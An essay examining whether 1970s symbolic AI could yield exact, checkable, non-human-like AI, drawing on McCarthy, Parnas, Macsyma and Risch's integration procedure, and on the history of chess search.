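# Does 1970s symbolic AI offer a route to computer-like AI that does not imitate human minds?

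## The proposal and the tradition it appeals to

Symbolic artificial intelligence (AI) programs represent facts and goals as explicit symbols and manipulate them by stated rules, often while searching through many possible combinations. This approach dominated AI research from the late 1950s until about 1990 and produced programs that proved theorems, played chess, solved calculus problems and advised doctors. Most AI systems now in use are based on neural networks instead. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historian's column in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that people used to formulate the rules and write the knowledge down explicitly, whereas a modern system trains itself on a mass of data and its knowledge is spread across the weights of its connections.

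The neural networks most people know are language models, which developers train to predict text, mostly written by people, and then usually train further to be useful. These models converse like people. Some people would prefer a system more like a computer, one that is exact and fast, has perfect memory, and reaches conclusions that a third party can check. They see no reason why such a system should have to think like a person. The symbolic programs of the 1970s ran on explicit rules, so their approach looks like a good one to return to.

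The strengths they have in mind are computer affordances, the things computers do readily and people do not, such as exact repetition, great speed, perfect recall, copying, and inference that anyone can check step by step. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* gives a similar list and adds that people tend to credit machines with thinking just when the machines show the traits least like those of thinking beings. Its list also includes never rebelling and never initiating any new action, and the second is a serious defect in a machine that has to act on its own.

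### Four claims in one

The proposal bundles four claims, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the rest.

- No imitation: people who build AI need not, and should not, copy the way people think.
- Scalability: the system keeps improving, or covers more of the world, as its builders add computing power, data or labour.
- Symbolic certainty: its conclusions follow from stated premises by checkable rules.
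- Competent action: it does well as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions over time to reach goals in an environment.

Many people hold parts of this proposal, but there is no standard statement of the whole, including its link to the symbolic AI of the 1970s. Scripting News' *AI should behave like a computer* (2025) comes close in spirit. The blogger had used ChatGPT in daily programming work, found it an incredible search engine but a fairly ignorant, controlling programming partner, and wanted it to start by behaving like a computer. This is mainly a complaint about how ChatGPT interacts with users, and a neural network that interacted differently might satisfy it. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) approaches the question through design. Aeroplanes were inspired by birds but do not fly like them, so perhaps AI should also depart from biology wherever another design is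 more efficient or powerful. The analogy does not favour logic and symbols over other non-biological designs.

The no-imitation claim is also ambiguous, because a program can imitate what people produce or how they produce it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls systems "functionalist" if they match human output through mechanisms unlike human ones, and puts most current AI in that class, including Watson, IBM's question-answering system. By this standard, a language model already meets half of the demand, since it is trained on human data but does not work the way humans do. If the objection is to copying human mechanisms, it applies to much of symbolic AI and mostly not to neural networks.

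Scalability does not require a nonhuman way of thinking either, since computers can copy any kind of thinking they run. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* illustrates this with a thought experiment about ordinary human-style thinking inside a machine. The most productive habits of thought, once somebody has worked hard to develop them, are immediately copied to ten thousand minds, and extra room for ideas brings more than proportional returns because ideas combine with each other.

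Scalability is the claim that is hardest to reconcile with the historical record. In "The bitter lesson", a 2019 essay summarised by Scientific American, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers since the 1950s have repeatedly tried to make computers intelligent by feeding them human insights about the rules of the world. Systems that put raw data and growing computing power into "search and learning", he argued, have repeatedly outperformed these attempts. This counts heavily against hand-written rules, which made up much of symbolic programs. But symbolic AI also relied heavily on search, one of the two methods Sutton backs, so someone who wants a machine that exploits computing power and ignores human ways of doing things could read the essay as support.

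### Facts, a rule and an inference

A small example shows what symbolic certainty covers. Suppose a hospital program holds two facts and one rule:

- allergic(Ann, penicillins)
- belongs(amoxicillin, penicillins)
- if allergic(p, c) and belongs(d, c), then unsafe(d, p)

The letters p, c and d are variables that stand for any patient, any class of drugs and any drug. The program looks for values that turn both conditions of the rule into facts it already holds. It finds p = Ann, c = penicillins and d = amoxicillin, and adds a new fact, unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann). A nurse can check that step by hand. The program will take the same step every time, as will a copy of it in another hospital.

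The guarantee is only that the conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. If a clerk typed another patient's allergy into Ann's record, the inference is still valid, but Ann goes without a drug that would have helped her.

John McCarthy, who led the attempt to build AI on logic, described the full-size version of such a program in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a guide for laymen. In his account of logical AI, a program's general knowledge, the facts of its situation and its goals are all sentences in a language of mathematical logic. The program decides what to do by inferring that certain actions are appropriate for achieving its goals, so the same mechanism is supposed to provide both symbolic certainty and competent action.

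Everyday knowledge is hard to handle with that mechanism. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from a set of premises A, it also follows from A together with any further premises B. People's everyday conclusions can be less permanent. McCarthy noted that when we hear of a bird, we may infer that it can fly, then take the conclusion back when we learn that it is a penguin. Since the 1970s researchers have added non-monotonic inference to logic so that programs can draw such default conclusions and withdraw them. A default conclusion is useful but weaker than the allergy inference, because new information can overturn it.

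Larger problems cause a different difficulty. The allergy program needed only one step, but a program that has to chain n steps, with b choices at each, faces b^n possible sequences. Ten choices at each of ten steps make ten billion sequences. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Programmers limit it with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for reducing the search. Some heuristics only change the order in which a program tries things. Others discard branches unexamined, and can discard the right answer with them. A proof found using such a heuristic is still valid, but failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

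*Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025) sees a smaller role for inference. It treats equating logical inference with human reasoning as a mistake, and regards symbolic inference as a way to write down and verify results that somebody or something has already obtained. It also faults the classical logical models for lacking reliable tools for learning. If this is right, symbolic inference might still provide certainty, but something else has to produce the results.

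### Simulators and engineers

Symbolic AI researchers never agreed on whether to copy people. In a brief history of the field in *Semantic Information Processing*, Marvin Minsky (1968), who led the AI group at MIT, described three avenues of research that had opened in the early 1950s. Dreyfus (1992) quotes the passage at length in *What Computers Still Can't Do*. One avenue led to self-organizing systems, which were large, loosely arranged collections of similar components that would, with luck, come to behave adaptively in the right environment. Today's neural networks descend from that work. Another avenue was to build working models of human behaviour, which required the machine's behaviour to match that of human subjects. Minsky's own group took the remaining avenue, which it called Artificial Intelligence, and tried to make machines intelligent "without any prejudice toward making the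 system simple, biological, or humanoid".

Minsky's phrase comes closer than anything else in the tradition to endorsing the proposal, but it is weaker than the proposal needs. A builder without prejudice is as free to borrow from people as to ignore them. Minsky was also ready to rely on ad hoc mechanisms where necessary, which is hard to reconcile with wanting guarantees.

The work on models of human behaviour was called cognitive simulation. Researchers wrote programs meant to reproduce the steps of human thought and judged them by how well they matched people. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led this work at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Their General Problem Solver (GPS), which dates from the late 1950s, compares the present state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an operation that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If the operation does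 not apply yet, GPS sets the subgoal of reaching a state where it does and starts the comparison again. One of its tasks was to turn one logical formula into another using a fixed list of permitted rules. Newell and Simon gave students the same task, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. GPS was thus an entirely symbolic program designed to imitate human thought.

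In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system that stores symbols, and builds, copies and alters structures made of them, has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The claim that these means are sufficient encourages engineers, because it implies that a suitable computer program could be intelligent. But if they are also necessary, anything intelligent must be a symbol system, including people. A symbolic program would then differ from a human mind in its details but not in kind, which makes the hypothesis an odd basis for AI that is meant not to think like us.

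*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that neural networks now produce the behaviours that cognitive scientists once cited as evidence that people think with symbols, so those behaviours no longer settle which step-by-step processes people use. The paper leaves room for symbols in a more abstract description of what minds compute, and it notes that the networks show these behaviours only after training on data that symbolic systems generated. Symbolic AI may therefore imitate human minds less than Newell and Simon believed, but the case that intelligence requires symbols is also weaker.

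Newell later wrote a history of the field's disputes, *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1983), and warned that he was a partisan in some of them. It lists "simulation versus engineering analysis" as an issue that had divided AI from the start and still did, with hardly anybody changing sides. The engineers liked to say that nobody builds a flying machine by simulating bird flight, so the planes-and-birds argument of 2025 is about as old as the field. Most of the simulators used human beings as a source of good ideas and relied on casual observation and introspection, while only a few examined experimental data.

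A related quarrel was over heuristics. The standard engineering view was that a programmer should study the problem and program the best solution available. Heuristic programming looked poorly thought out by comparison. Newell gives the example of the logician Hao Wang, whose theorem prover used known results in mathematical logic and performed much better than the Logic Theorist, an early program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. The AI researchers defended their work against this more computer-like method by saying they wanted to find out how humans would solve such problems.

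### McCarthy's reply to Lighthill

McCarthy sided with the engineers but had his own theory, which he stated most plainly in an argument about funding. In the early 1970s the British Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a hydrodynamicist who was new to AI, to survey the field and help it decide on grants. The Lighthill report of 1973 divided the work into advanced automation (category A), building robots (category B), and computer studies of the central nervous system (category C). Category B was meant to be a bridge between the other two. Lighthill considered it worth doing only to the extent that it helped them, and he found that it had not.

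McCarthy wrote in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that the classification left out AI's main business, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving "independently of applications and independently of its realization in animals or humans". His argument assumes that how a problem gets solved depends more on the class of problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require look-ahead whether the apparatus consists of neurons or transistors. A person or a machine has to isolate the relevant information from everything it has encountered, and has to divide a problem into weakly connected parts that it can think about separately.

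This is a better reason for not copying people than Minsky's phrase offers, because it gives researchers something else to study. But anyone who draws on McCarthy should still expect a fair amount of convergence with human thinking. If the problem dictates the process, a machine designed without studying people will still end up looking ahead, judging what is relevant and dividing problems into parts, because it has to cope with the same world.

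McCarthy also objected to relying on brute speed. Looking back decades later, he held that whenever computers need a great deal of computation to do as well as people, their designers have failed to understand the intellectual mechanisms the task requires. This complaint will seem strange to someone who values computers for their speed.

Much of the exactness achieved in practice comes from people preparing the environment beforehand, as McCarthy's reply to Lighthill illustrates. Lighthill had observed that conventional engineering beat AI at landing aircraft automatically. McCarthy agreed, because radio signals fix the aircraft's position relative to a straight runway that somebody has guaranteed to be clear. The conventional method would no longer apply if the aircraft had no radio signals and had to find an unprepared dirt strip, tell it apart from the roads, and watch for cows, potholes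 and mud. Driving a car in uncontrolled surroundings would be harder still, and the AI techniques of 1974 were nowhere near ready for it.

McCarthy also criticized his own side, and several of his criticisms concern scalability. He wrote that every so often somebody invents a general scheme that can supposedly handle any problem once the machine has the specific knowledge. Two examples were GPS and PLANNER, a programming language for reasoning towards goals. The belief that everything would fit into these two schemes led to published predictions about what computers would achieve and when, and the predictions failed. AI researchers had known from the beginning about the combinatorial explosion, which Lighthill treated as a recent disappointment, though McCarthy conceded that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

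### Parnas against human methods

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), the software engineer David Parnas recounts learning about AI from some of the field's founders as a student at Carnegie, and argues bluntly against copying human methods. He says these methods evolved to suit our limited senses and limbs. Computers have better sensors and can apply mathematics that is not practical for people, so human methods are very unlikely to be the best ones for computers. A driver going somewhere new will tend to modify a familiar route, while a navigation device calculates one from scratch and often finds a better one. Parnas also cites a study of temperature control in buildings. An AI program monitored individual rooms and switched the heating or cooling on as needed. Engineers instead modelled how heat flowed through the building, including the effect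 of sunlight, and pumped it from one part to another. Their system held the temperature steadier and used less energy.

People are also bad at explaining how they do things. Early AI teachers had their students interview readers about how they told an "8" from a "B", and the rules the readers gave failed whenever anyone programmed them.

The column includes a story from when Parnas was a new professor. He asked Newell and, separately, Robert Floyd how to recognise a good topic for a doctoral student. Each gave an example of a good thesis and a bad one, and Floyd's bad example was the thesis Newell had called good. It presented an AI program that took the grammar of a language and generated a parser, software that works out the structure of text in that language. Newell liked the thesis because it showed that AI could solve practical problems. Floyd, a pioneer of parsing, objected that nobody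 could tell him which class of grammars the program could handle, and that he could prove known mathematical techniques already handled a larger class.

Floyd's objection is that the program's users had no way to know where it would stop working, though it may well have produced correct parsers most of the time. Parnas turns this into a rule that allows heuristics in only two situations. The first is when the specification permits several acceptable solutions and the heuristic merely picks among them or decides the order in which to present them. The second is when the heuristic speeds up a search that is already guaranteed to find a solution or establish that none exists. Parnas calls any other use "untrustworthy programming". People can live by rules of thumb because most of them will balk when a rule suggests something stupid, whereas a computer will follow the rule anyway.

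In his column, Parnas attacks the AI of the 1960s, much of it symbolic AI of the kind the proposal would revive. Simon supervised another of the theses Parnas criticizes, on a 1967 program that answered typed questions about drawings. Parnas sat on the examining committee, tried the program and broke it repeatedly, and Simon replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Parnas instead recommends mathematical analysis and programs with a documented domain of use. His recommendations support the no-imitation claim and the goal of certainty, but not a return to the 1970s to achieve them.

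Some of the column's claims also no longer hold. Parnas wrote that nobody had solved character recognition and that conventional mathematical algorithms outperform neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* describes neural networks exceeding expectations in one application after another during the 2010s, including Go and protein folding. Parnas could be right that human methods suit computers badly and still be wrong about what will replace them. Floyd's question about the class of cases a program can handle is as hard to answer for a neural network as it was for the parser generator.

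### Minds unlike ours

Some writers have been less interested in the method discussed so far than in the result, a non-human mind, which they often call an alien mind. Such a mind is a system that solves problems by processes unlike those of people.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, took up the idea as a warning. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He concluded that only humans ought to attempt some acts of thought, and that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom while no one knows how to make computers wise. This limit is moral rather than technical, and Dreyfus thought Weizenbaum had conceded far too much, arguing that even everyday talk has meaning only against a background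 of shared concerns.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman gave the subject a more neutral framing in his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, explains that this space includes the human and animal minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, takes up Sloman's task by treating every mind as software, and shows that on this assumption there are infinitely many minds. A space that large has room for a mind that works like a computer, but its size is no evidence that such a mind would be good at anything.

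The technology writer Kevin Kelly is the enthusiast of the three. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) suggests that AI might as well stand for "Alien Intelligence", and that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us. He argues that human thinking looks general only because we have met so few other kinds, and that problems like quantum gravity may need several kinds of mind working together. His examples include software that can pick one face out of some three billion, and the self-driving car, which is less distractible than a human driver. He singles out statistical skill as their strength, which is very different from the rules and proofs of the 1970s. By 2015 the idea of a non-human mind was no longer tied to symbolic AI.

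Kelly also expects that people will find it hard to accept answers from an alien intelligence, and points to the unease over mathematical proofs done by computer. This unease suggests that checkable steps may not be enough to win trust, since a formal proof is about as checkable as reasoning gets.

Behind the unease is a broader objection that a non-human mind would make a poor agent, which has three versions. The first is that such a mind cannot tell what matters, because without human needs and experience it has no way to pick the few relevant facts out of the countless true ones. The second is that it cannot work with people, because neither can follow the other's reasoning. The third is that people cannot trust it with goals, because it may pursue exactly what they wrote down and miss what they wanted.

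## Macsyma and symbolic integration

Symbolic integration means finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula. Differentiation is mechanical because applying the chain and product rules correctly always gives the answer, but integration has no such simple recipe. Students learn a handful of methods, such as substituting a new variable for part of the expression, and find out by practice which one to try. Researchers at MIT took up integration as an AI problem around 1960. Within ten years the field had gone from a program that searched much as students do to a mathematical procedure that no student would carry out by hand.

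### From student to expert

The first of these programs was SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator), which Slagle (1961) presented in his doctoral thesis under Minsky, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*. SAINT first checked whether the integrand, the formula to be integrated, matched a standard form with a known answer. If it did not, the program used rules of thumb to generate other problems whose solution would solve the original, picked the one that looked simplest, and repeated the process on it. Many of these attempts failed. For cot⁴ x, for example, the substitution y = tan x produces 1/(y⁴(1 + y²)), which SAINT could not integrate, so it also had to try y = cot x.

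In a journal paper, Slagle put SAINT at about the level of a good college freshman. It solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT calculus examinations, in an average of two minutes each. Slagle compared SAINT's results with those of students, but not its individual steps, so although the program borrowed human methods, it was not a cognitive simulation like GPS.

Joel Moses, another of Minsky's students, replaced most of the search with knowledge of the subject. His program SIN, described in *Symbolic Integration* (Moses 1967), works in three stages. The first looks for an expression that appears in the integrand together with a constant multiple of its derivative. In x·exp(x²), for instance, the derivative of x² is 2x, and the factor x is half of that, so the integral is exp(x²)/2. If this fails, the second stage uses local clues, such as a sine or a square root, to choose one of eleven specialised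 methods. The chosen method checks that it applies before doing any work. The third stage uses general methods that need a lot of search or machinery.

Moses tested SIN on the 86 problems in Slagle's thesis. SAINT had solved 84 of them in an average of 2.4 minutes. SIN solved all 86 in an average of 2.4 seconds. It solved 45 in its first stage and needed its last stage for only two. As Moses pointed out, the sixtyfold gain in speed is misleading, because SIN ran on a slightly faster machine and was mostly compiled, while SAINT was mostly interpreted, which is much slower. On equal terms, SIN would have been about three times as fast, because both programs spent most of their time on routine algebra such as simplification.

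The larger difference was how directly SIN reached its answers. SAINT's slowest problem took it 18 minutes and nine subproblems, while SIN needed nine seconds and one subproblem. Yet Moses also modelled SIN on people. He wanted it to behave like his idea of an expert human integrator, so he had mainly replaced a novice with an expert as the model. He accepted that SIN might reject some problems it had the machinery to solve, because he thought it more important for a program to have a good understanding of what it could do than to solve a few more problems by searching.

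SIN showed the exactness that people want from computers. Harold McIntosh, a physicist, had used a printed table to solve eleven difficult integrals for a paper. After Moses adapted it, SIN solved them too and exposed minor errors in McIntosh's answers.

### Deciding whether an integral exists

When SAINT failed, its user could not tell whether the problem had no answer or the program had missed it. Mathematicians had long wanted a method that would settle this for elementary functions, which are built from constants and a variable using arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms. (These include trigonometric functions, which can be written using complex exponentials.) Manuel Bronstein's *Symbolic Integration Tutorial* quotes G. H. Hardy, who wrote in 1916 that "there is reason to suppose that no such method can be given".

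Robert Risch found a procedure that decides in a finite number of steps whether an elementary function has an elementary integral, and computes the integral if there is one. *The problem of integration in finite terms* (Risch, 1969) dealt with exponentials and logarithms, and *The solution of the problem of integration in finite terms* (Risch, 1970) extended the result to expressions with roots. The procedure treats each exponential or logarithm as a new variable and reduces questions about the outermost layer of a formula to questions about simpler layers.

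Two similar-looking integrands, x·exp(x²) and exp(x²), illustrate the reasoning, which rests on a theorem Joseph Liouville published in 1835. If an elementary function has an elementary integral, that integral is built only from functions already in the integrand, apart from possible constant multiples of logarithms. For a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) times exp(x²), the only possible form of an elementary integral is therefore R·exp(x²), where R is also a rational function. The derivative of this form is (R′ + 2xR)·exp(x²).

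For x·exp(x²), we therefore need R′ + 2xR = x. The constant R = 1/2 works, so the integral is exp(x²)/2, the same result SIN's shortcut gave.

For exp(x²) the equation is R′ + 2xR = 1, and no rational function satisfies it:

1. Suppose the denominator of R, in lowest terms, is zero at some point a, real or complex. Near a, R grows like 1/(x − a)^m for some whole number m of at least 1. Its derivative grows faster, like 1/(x − a)^(m+1), and 2xR grows too slowly to cancel it. The left side would then be infinite at a, but the right side is 1. So R has no such denominator and must be a polynomial.
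2. R cannot be zero, because the left side would then be zero. If R has degree n, then 2xR has degree n + 1, and R′ has a lower degree. The left side therefore has degree n + 1, which is at least 1, while the right side has degree 0.

So exp(x²) has no elementary integral, however long anyone searches.

The advantage over student methods is clearer in one of the problems Moses used to demonstrate SIN, the integral of (1 + 2x²)·exp(x²). A student who split the sum and tried to integrate exp(x²) and 2x²·exp(x²) separately would get stuck, because neither has an elementary integral. But the equation R′ + 2xR = 1 + 2x² has the solution R = x, so the integral of the whole is x·exp(x²).

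The procedure shows the certainty that symbolic methods can offer at their best. Users also know in advance which class of problems it covers, which answers Floyd's question about the parser generator. But a finding that an integral has no formula depends on which functions the formula may use. Singer, Saunders and Caviness extended Liouville's theorem to integrals that may also contain special functions, such as the error function used in statistics. The integral of exp(x²) has a formula if a suitable error function is allowed.

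### Recognising zero

Risch's procedure assumes that it is possible to tell whether an expression equals zero. A program must do this constantly, if only to avoid dividing by an expression that equals zero but doesn't appear to. Daniel Richardson announced in 1966 that no general method can do this for a fairly ordinary class of functions. The class includes the rational numbers, π, the logarithm of 2, exponentials, sines, cosines and the logarithm of |x|.

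Moses sketches the proof in an appendix to the thesis. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had shown that no procedure can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has whole-number solutions. These equations are polynomials in several unknowns, except that one unknown may also appear as a power of 2. Write such an equation as Q = 0 and consider

sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₙ) + Q² = 0

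where the unknowns may now be any real numbers. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, and sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number, so this equation has a solution exactly when the original does. With some further work, Richardson turned it into a function M of one variable that is zero everywhere if there is no solution, and equal to 1 along some stretch of the line if there is one. Anyone who could always recognise zero could therefore solve the unsolvable problem.

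The same function M also rules out a general method of integration for this class. If M is zero everywhere, M·exp(x²) has an elementary integral. Otherwise, the product equals exp(x²) on some interval, and exp(x²) has no elementary integral.

Researchers disagreed at the time about how much this mattered. Richardson's proof needs the absolute value function, which is not elementary in Liouville's sense, and Risch and others thought Richardson's problem might not be well posed. Moses replied that even without absolute values, awkward questions about constants such as e and π would remain. Richardson's and Risch's theorems are compatible because Risch's applies where we can already determine whether an expression equals zero.

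### Programs that fall short of the theorem

Existing software also implements only part of what the theorem shows is possible. *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration* (Desmond, 2026) describes how current systems work. SymPy, a free algebra package, uses part of the Risch procedure and falls back on heuristics. Mathematica combines part of it with pattern matching and lookup tables. RUBI uses none of it and relies on about 6,700 hand-written rules. FriCAS has the most complete open-source version of the procedure for exponentials and logarithms, which made up most of Desmond's tests.

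Desmond's own method uses no human knowledge of how to integrate. It lists every formula up to a certain size, differentiates each one, and stores the results. To integrate a formula, it searches for that formula among the stored derivatives. Desmond used this catalogue to test the other systems on problems known to have answers. Out of 13,993 such problems built from arithmetic and powers, SymPy failed on 218 and Mathematica on 411, even after long runs with many strategies. In the wider study, all six systems that Desmond tried failed on the same three integrals. So when algebra software returns an integral unevaluated, the user usually cannot conclude that no elementary answer exists.

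This method is about as computer-like as integration gets, since it relies entirely on speed and perfect recall. It also suffers from combinatorial explosion. For one set of operations, there were 56 million candidate formulas of up to nine symbols, and removing the duplicates took several days on tens of processor cores. Desmond also had to compare formulas statistically rather than by proof. The program evaluates each one at 60 random points and treats two formulas as equal if all the values match to ten significant figures, so a false match is possible but extraordinarily unlikely.

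### Macsyma and its users

Macsyma brought this research into everyday use. In *Program Is Data*, White (1977) traces it to SIN and to MATHLAB, an earlier algebra system. According to a draft history from the project behind Maxima, Macsyma's free descendant, William Martin, Carl Engelman and Moses designed the core in July 1968, and coding began a year later. In *The MACSYMA System*, Martin and Fateman list limits, integration, equation solving and simplification among its abilities, and say that users could define their own patterns and manipulations. The University of Delaware's *Macsyma* page dates the MIT project from 1967 to about 1982 and names NASA and the Department of Energy among its sponsors.

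Macsyma grew because programmers kept adding mathematics to it. According to teaching slides from MIT, it had 5,000 operations, which were independent of each other and driven by the user. The user decided what to compute, in what order, and what to do with the result. Macsyma therefore offers little evidence on whether a symbolic system can act competently in the world, because it did not have to choose its own goals or cope with surprises.

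Stating a problem can take more understanding than solving it. McIntosh needed answers written with the arcsine function, but SIN sometimes produced equivalent answers with logarithms, so Moses had to add a method to it. Moses also considered a school puzzle: at what time between four and five o'clock do the hands of a clock point in opposite directions? If x is the number of minutes past four, the hour hand has a 20-minute lead and moves a twelfth as fast, so x = 20 + x/12 + 30, and x is 54 6/11. Any algebra program could solve that equation. Turning the puzzle into the equation requires knowledge of clocks and circles, and Moses judged this beyond the AI programs of 1967, though not far beyond them.

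### Why it stopped being called AI

Buchberger (2021), in *Symbolic Computation in Software Science*, recalls that people once classed integration, like chess, as an AI task involving lots of heuristics. When he founded a research institute in Austria in 1985, he was torn between "artificial intelligence" and "symbolic computation" for its name. He chose "symbolic computation" to stress the logical and mathematical approach over the psychological and experimental one. He also thinks that difficulty is a poor definition of AI, because people soon regard any "hard" problem as easy once an algorithm solves it.

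The original label rested on a weak argument. In the lecture slides *Symbolic Integration*, Fateman asks students to find the flaws in the argument that calculus problems must require intelligence because humans are intelligent, MIT freshmen are especially intelligent, and those freshmen study calculus.

The programs themselves also changed, so shifting standards are only part of the explanation. Moses's thesis calls SIN a heuristic program. In another report, he described a "purely algorithmic" program that could integrate all but two of the problems SAINT had solved. His survey "Symbolic integration: the stormy decade", in the August 1971 issue of Communications of the ACM, credits AI with SAINT and much of SIN, and mathematics with the results of Richardson and Risch. AI researchers had shown that a computer could do symbolic integration, but the guarantee came from mathematics that began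 with Liouville, long before there were computers. This weakens the case for treating the AI of that period as the source of symbolic certainty, although its programs and its programming language, LISP, helped put the mathematics to use.

### Neural networks and language models

In 2019, Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a neural network to guess integrals. They wrote formulas as sequences of symbols, and the network translated each integrand into its integral as if between languages. Training examples were easy to produce in bulk by differentiating random formulas and pairing each derivative with its original formula. The literature review in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) notes that the networks did poorly on problems generated by a different method from their training examples, as Lample and Charton themselves reported. It also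 cites later researchers who found that networks with near-perfect scores on standard test sets regularly failed to integrate the sum of two expressions they could integrate separately, a step that any program applying the rule for sums gets right.

General-purpose language models have since become much stronger. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) generated 35,368 variants of 100 university-level problems, 30 of them integrals. Some add symbols, so that x²·exp(x) becomes x²·exp(Fx), while others insert random numbers or complicated expressions that equal 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, working without code, solved 78.5% of the full set, with DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini just behind, while SymPy solved 39.2%.

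The gap partly reflects the choice of problems. More than half of the variants contain the disguised 1s, and SymPy solved only 21.9% of this group. It never recognised two of the five hardest disguises. This is a practical case of the zero problem, because showing that an expression equals 1 is the same as showing that the expression minus 1 equals zero. On the variants with added symbols, SymPy scored 56.7%, against 78.8% for the best model. SymPy is also not the strongest algebra system, and the scores cover limits, series and differential equations as well as integrals. Still, the models scored higher than SymPy in every group of variants, and they date from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

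The models' errors also followed a pattern one would not expect from a rule-based program. Shalyt and colleagues found that replacing every added symbol with the number 1 was enough to lower the models' scores, even though it leaves a problem mathematically unchanged. Algebra software also makes mistakes. WolframAlpha, for example, gave a false answer to one of the limits.

A user can catch most such mistakes in an integral, whichever kind of system produced it, by differentiating the answer and comparing the result with the original integrand. If a language model answers that no elementary integral exists, this check doesn't help, and the user needs an argument like the one about R above.

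## Chess programs and endgame databases

Chess programming, like symbolic integration, began with attempts to copy skilled people and later moved away from imitation. But no one found a theorem like Risch's for chess, so the programs still had to search. Unlike Macsyma, a chess program also has to choose its own actions, against an opponent who is trying to thwart it, though nothing in the game is hidden and the rules never change.

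In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a chess program to search for a move. A full-width search examines every legal move down to some depth, while a selective search uses heuristics to pick a few promising moves and ignores the others, much as a human player does. According to *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026), the choice between them still organises the design of chess programs.

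In the late 1950s, Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote a chess program that Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, describes as the first that aimed to imitate the play of grandmasters. It took more than an hour per move. The work continued at Carnegie, where programmers treated a book by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot as authoritative. De Groot had found that grandmasters were uncannily good at reconstructing chess positions, and that this skill declined steadily through masters and experts to ordinary club players.

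### Minimax and alpha–beta search

Chess programs usually choose a move by minimax. The program generates its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores each position at that depth on features such as material and mobility, with high scores good for White. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest score among the positions one move later if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is.

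Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of 5, 3 and 4. Black will choose the 3, so A is worth 3 to White. The first reply to B scores 1. Black can therefore hold White to 1 or less after B, and White should play A whatever the other two replies lead to, so the program can skip them. Alpha–beta search applies this reasoning throughout the tree of moves. It is named after the two limits it tracks, alpha (the score White is already sure of) and beta (the score Black can already hold White to).

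Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, studied how much this can save. If every position offers w moves and the search goes d half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), there are w^d final positions. At best, alpha–beta has to examine only

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. For a typical chess position with 35 moves and a depth of 6, the reasoning goes as follows. To establish that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good White move at each of White's three turns, but must try all of Black's replies. That makes 35³, or 42,875, final positions. To establish that Black can hold White to the same score, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns and all of White's moves, which makes another 42,875. The two sets share one position, at the end of the line where both sides play their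 best. The total is 85,749, against 1,838,265,625 for plain minimax.

To reach alpha–beta's best case, the program would have to examine the best move first wherever the order matters. Griffith pointed out that this amounts to knowing the best move in every position beforehand, which would leave little reason to search. However, approximate orderings work surprisingly well. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* suggests scoring the positions one move ahead and sorting them by score, and finds that alpha–beta usually performs reasonably close to its best case. Parnas would allow this use of heuristics, because a bad ordering slows the search but never changes the answer.

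A program that searches six half-moves deep proves only that its move is best according to its own scores for the positions at that depth. Those scores are guesses, so the move can still be a mistake.

### From Chess 4.0 to Deep Blue

When the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held its first computer chess championship in 1970, top players considered the programs a joke. Communications of the ACM describes one program that made the worst possible move twice in a row because of a bug.

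The dominant program of the following years was Chess, written by students at Northwestern University. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, versions up to 3.6 were selective, searching only the moves picked out by a "plausible move generator". In 1973 two of its programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, wrote a new program, Chess 4.0, instead of revising the old one again. Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, calls its switch to full-width search a major turning point that took advantage of the speed of new computers. Chess 4.0 won that year's ACM championship, and in January 1974 it tied for third place in a tournament with 50 human players. The selective versions had also won the ACM title, so the title alone is weak evidence of which method was better.

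McCarthy's reply to Lighthill had explained well why selective programs made mistakes. Most of their errors came from not examining the right line, and fewer from misjudging a final position. McCarthy wanted better selection, and expected master-level play to require "chess ideas". A program would have to recognise patterns, solve a simplified problem such as how to use an advanced pawn and a rook together, and apply the result to the actual board. Slate and Atkin's cruder remedy was to examine every move, which requires no chess ideas and ensures that the program overlooks no move within its search depth.

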